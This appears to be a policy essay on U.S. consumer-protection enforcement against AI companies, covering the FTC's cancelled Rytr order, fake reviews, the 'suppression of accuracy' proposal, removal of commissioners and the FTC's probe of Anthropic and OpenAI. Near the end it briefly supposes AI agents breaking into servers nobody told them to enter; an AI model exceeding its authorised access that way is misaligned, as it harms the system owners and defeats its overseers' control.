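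In *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the decision "a green light for scammers." Sam Levine, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, had attacked the whole review when the White House ordered it. In Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025), he predicted a "free-for-all" in which the best-connected companies would escape the law.

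Supporters saw the decision to set aside the order as a correction. Christopher Mufarrige, Levine's successor, said in the FTC's announcement that the agency should target "fraud and tangible consumer harm" and not condemn a technology for its potential misuse. SIIA (2024), a software trade association with nearly 400 members, had made the same distinction a year earlier. It accepted the other four cases in Operation AI Comply but asked the FTC to withdraw this one. It could not see how the review feature differed from Rytr's email feature, which could also write a fictitious review. One difference is that Rytr labelled the review feature for that purpose and built it to need almost no information from the reviewer.

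Winters's criticism goes too far in one respect, because posting fake reviews is still illegal. The FTC's 2024 Consumer Review Rule bans fake reviews, including those written by AI, and the buying of positive or negative reviews. The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith reports that about 30 minutes after cancelling the Rytr order, the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the rule. Fox Rothschild interprets the two announcements as a shift in enforcement from toolmakers to the businesses that publish the reviews.

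Those businesses are the more obvious wrongdoers, and the rule lets the FTC seek penalties for a first offence, which it could not have done against Rytr under Section 5 alone. They are also harder to catch. Truth in Advertising warned that even regulators find it nearly impossible to tell a fake review from a real one, and a single supplier may serve thousands of customers. But banning one supplier achieves little if others offer the same thing. Consumer Reports asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington and got all ten, with praise for particular dishes. The Rytr order and its cancellation probably both had little effect on the number of fake reviews online.

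### Three hypothetical sellers

A company that sold only fake reviews and advertised 500 five-star ratings by Friday would be liable under the 2025 order because its product is inherently deceptive. Ferguson's dissent supports the same result. SIIA did not object to Khan's example of a developer who should have known that scammers would use its tool to make deepfakes of tax officials. But if the review company disguised its purpose by dropping the advertisement, adding an "edit your draft" button and bundling the reviews with an email writer, it could point to a legitimate use. The FTC might then have to prove intent from internal messages or sales calls. As precedent for liability based on intent, Ferguson cited the Supreme Court's 2005 *Grokster* decision, which held file-sharing companies liable because they distributed their software with the aim of promoting copyright infringement.

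Suppose a restaurant owner sends an honest drafting service proof that a rival is posting the service's drafts under invented names. If the service keeps supplying the rival, it is in much the same position as the clockmaker in *Waltham Watch*. The knowledge rule works well here because the service can close one account without withdrawing the tool from everyone else. But a service that never checks how customers use its drafts is less likely to learn of misuse. The words "reason to know" ought to stop companies from profiting by avoiding such knowledge. After Rytr, though, a company could reasonably conclude that suspicious volumes alone do not oblige it to investigate.

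A general chatbot would probably be safe under either approach. It has many lawful uses, so it isn't inherently deceptive, and its developer does not usually know what a particular user will do with a paragraph of text. Consumer Reports, which supported the case against Rytr, agreed that a chatbot is different because anticipating every misuse costs more and restrictions could block valuable uses. It still thought developers should take some steps against fake reviews. The 2025 order does not settle whether a company has reason to know of a coming violation when a user types the word "fake" into the request, as Consumer Reports did. The company's system has then received a plain description of what the user wants, even if no employee reads it, but the same request could come from a researcher building a detector for fake reviews.

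## Who decides when existing law is used

The FTC made the Rytr order final in December 2024 and set it aside in December 2025, although the wording of Section 5 had not changed. The agency could reverse itself because it has enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose which violations to pursue and on what legal theory. Courts almost never force an agency to bring a case it has declined, and the FTC Act gives consumers no right to sue under Section 5. Whoever controls the FTC therefore decides much of what the statute means for AI companies in practice.

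### Presidential control of the FTC

Congress tried to prevent any one person from controlling the FTC. The commission typically has three members from the president's party and two from the opposing party, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Under the FTC Act, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, who had been in the majority against Rytr. He did not accuse Slaughter of any of these failings. The reason given in her termination letter, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, was that her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities".

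Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling about an FTC commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt had fired. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The justices held, 6–3, that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove the heads of agencies that exercise executive power (Sidley, *The End of the Independent Agency*, 2026).

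The ruling does not change the tests for deception and unfairness, and a company can still make the FTC prove its case in court. But a president can now fire a commissioner over a single vote. Justice Elena Kagan had warned at an earlier stage of the case that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence". One democratic argument for the change is that voters cannot remove a commissioner but can vote out a president who directs one.

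The loss of minority commissioners still means less scrutiny of the FTC's decisions. Ferguson and Holyoak exposed weaknesses in the Rytr case while they were in the minority. When the FTC set aside the order, it had no Democrat left to examine Ferguson's reasoning in the same way.

### The proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws. It directed the FTC to issue a policy statement on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish a draft and released it on 1 July 2026, two days after the Supreme Court's ruling. In the FTC announcement, Ferguson said that public comments would help the agency write a policy that advances the President's goal of American dominance in AI.

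The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) begins by arguing that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within technical and resource limits. It cites marketing slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket". To support its claim that consumers rely on such marketing, it cites a report that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

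On this view, consumers reasonably expect a system to serve their goals, which often include getting a true answer. The commissioners accept that a chatbot must also balance other aims, such as clarity and brevity. But if a developer has secretly trained it to put "equity" first, or to correct "historical injustices", its answers may mislead users about something that matters to them, which would be deception under Section 5.

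The argument applies whatever the developer's motive, including compliance with state law. Suppose a landlord buys software that predicts which applicants will fall behind on rent. The vendor adjusts the scores to even out results between racial groups but lets the landlord believe they are its best predictions. On the FTC's theory, the vendor may have deceived the landlord even if a state law required the adjustment. The vendor could avoid liability by telling customers prominently what the system prioritises, rather than burying the notice in its terms of service.

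The commissioners named Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that may push companies into such adjustments. They concluded that Section 5 impliedly preempts, or overrides, a law like this to the extent that the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed and rewritten the act in May, and Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the rules at the centre of the dispute were gone. The commissioners applied their argument to the revised version as well.

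The proposed policy statement on AI accuracy would do little about most of the wrong answers that chatbots give. The commissioners exclude "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026). A group of 21 attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), objected to this exclusion because developers may be able to prevent many of these errors as the technology improves, and leaving them in would then be a design choice.

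### Objections and support

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argued that no neutral, unaltered model exists for developers to return to. After a language model has learned patterns from text, developers must train it to answer questions usefully, which requires choosing which answers are better. The groups consider these choices protected expression, like a newspaper's editorial decisions. They also warned that a future commission could use the same power to police models' answers about climate science or vaccine safety.

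Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), three lawyers at the think tank TechFreedom, would limit the FTC to policing chatbots' commercial speech. *Comments of TechFreedom* accepts that the FTC could act against a chatbot that recommends a product because of a hidden payment, but denies that it can police the objectivity of ordinary answers. In 2004 the FTC's chair, Timothy Muris, refused to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not evaluate it without evaluating the news itself. Encyclopedia publishers had promised accuracy and impartiality more explicitly than AI companies do, yet the FTC pursued them over their sales practices.

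This objection does not apply to every claim about accuracy. The FTC could check the accuracy figure for Workado's text detector without judging anyone's politics, but it has no comparable way to check whether a chatbot's account of a disputed historical event is fair.

Some critics share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that the strictest large state could set the national standard because companies cannot build fifty versions of the same model. But its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) opposes using Section 5 for "algorithmic speech-policing" and asks Congress to write a national framework instead. The libertarian Cato Institute also agreed that state laws raise free speech problems, but urged the FTC to be restrained about its own authority.

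The proposal had some support. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, accepted that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer-protection issue, but its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) finds the proposal incomplete. Sayyed agreed that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues objectives materially different from those they expect. He also endorsed excluding hallucinations and treating motive as irrelevant.

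Sayyed's criticisms are probably the most damaging, because he holds the commissioners to the FTC's own policies. He considers much of the marketing they quote puffery, exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The 90 percent figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but not what they believe about how developers train models. The main evidence that companies distort facts is a single news account of an employee's remarks. Sayyed also sees no conflict that would justify preemption, since a company can follow a state law and tell its customers that it has done so.

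The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would not bind courts. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. A developer might still change its models to avoid an investigation.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC also opened an investigation of leading AI developers in the summer of 2026, as concern grew about security incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Speaking about responsibility for agents at a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson argued that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to shield the companies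 behind them.

The probe became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the probe to scrutiny of security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. Press reports also named METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) points out that the accord may give the FTC more to enforce, because the agency can act against a developer that breaks its public commitments.

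On 15 October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas were civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents or testimony but do not mean that a company has broken the law. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

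The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic had warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the FTC chose its targets because of evidence or politics, and the President's power to fire commissioners makes political motives harder to rule out. As of early December, the testimony demands appeared to be the latest public step, and the FTC had announced no charges against either company.

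### Ferguson's 2024 standards

In the Rytr case, Ferguson wanted proof of harm and evidence that the company had misled someone or knew of unlawful use. He also said the FTC had no power to regulate AI.

Both of his 2026 moves can be defended on those terms, because they concern what a developer claims about its own system or what that system does, not what customers might do with it. A developer that secretly steers its chatbot's answers looks more like DoNotPay than like Rytr.

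The investigation fits this defence fairly well so far. The security incidents actually happened, and asking for documents before bringing a case is a good way to find the evidence of knowledge and harm that the Rytr complaint lacked. The FTC also has a precedent for treating poor security as unfair, since a federal appeals court upheld that use of Section 5 in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham.

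A formal complaint would be harder to reconcile with Ferguson's standards. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may be badly harmed without being a customer of the agent's developer. Ferguson made the same distinction between victims and customers for deepfakes in 2024. The FTC would probably need evidence that consumers were hurt, for example because the agent exposed their personal data, or that the developer had made false claims about safety. The demand for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering a case based on false safety claims.

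The accuracy proposal fits Ferguson's standards much less well. DoNotPay made specific claims that the FTC could compare with the product. In the proposal, the commissioners infer one promise for a whole industry, partly from slogans. Ferguson also objected that the Rytr theory threatened tools people use to write, and the accuracy proposal would have the FTC judge their output. The civil-liberties group ACLU (2026) reminded him of his 2025 statement that the agency would "leave the legislating to the people's representatives in Congress and in the States".

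The commissioners could reply that they do not prescribe any design, because a developer may keep any objective it properly discloses. But they apply that principle unevenly. Sayyed notes that they exempt cybersecurity limits, although an undisclosed safety refusal also steers a user away from what she wanted. If a Democratic majority instead inferred from the same slogans that every chatbot company had promised answers free of racial bias, Ferguson would probably object that Congress had never authorised such a rule.

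### State attorneys general

States have their own consumer-protection laws, many similar to Section 5, and the president cannot fire the attorneys general who enforce them. Two settlements show how far they can make up for changes at the FTC.

In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to warn customers about potentially harmful uses. The FTC later used the same theory against Workado, so a state could continue such cases even if the FTC stopped.

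The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, does more to offset the federal retreat. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million over allegations that included failing to test its AI lending models for unequal effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. The FTC and the CFPB gave up disparate-impact enforcement in lending the following year. Massachusetts can still bring such cases under its own law, but borrowers in states that do not pursue them have lost much of their former federal protection.

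State enforcement also depends on state elections, and the accuracy proposal could weaken it further. If courts accepted the FTC's view of preemption, a lender might argue that Section 5 overrides a state requirement to adjust its model. The attorneys general replied that the FTC Act has no clause preempting state law and that only Congress or the courts can decide the question. In the same comment, Massachusetts cited the Earnest settlement as an example of holding companies accountable for algorithms that break existing law.

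### Arguments for and against relying on existing law

At the September event, Ferguson said Congress should consider new powers only after product-liability and consumer-protection laws prove insufficient. Even then, he would not want lawmakers to listen only to established AI companies about how to regulate them. The concern is reasonable, because a large developer can afford compliance costs that might keep a new competitor out.

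Older statutes can also contain quite precise duties. The ACLU points to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which the FTC has used against RealPage and RentGrow over automated tenant-screening tools that produced inaccurate reports. The agency announced the RentGrow settlement in July 2026, the same month as the accuracy proposal. The statute regulates the accuracy of such reports, so the FTC did not need to infer a promise from a slogan.

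The best argument against relying on existing law is that some old statutes assume a human wrongdoer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. The main federal hacking statute requires that a person intentionally access a computer. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, there may be no one who meets that test. Ferguson's comparison with a tool does not resolve this problem, because he was describing a tool that does what someone tells it to do.

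Existing law also tends to be enforced after the harm is done. Section 5 contains no general audit requirement, whereas New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools under a law that the ACLU cites as a legitimate way to regulate AI.

Broad wording also lets officials pressure companies to change lawful products without bringing a case. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF raised this concern about the accuracy proposal. A narrower statute would leave less room for such pressure, but officials would still choose when to enforce it. Legislators can also change their minds, as Colorado's did when they rewrote the state's AI Act two years after passing it.

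Congress can also pass a narrow law to cover harms that existing law does not reach. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, and makes the FTC responsible for enforcement. Ferguson had not wanted to stretch Section 5 to protect deepfake victims, and the Act protects some of them.
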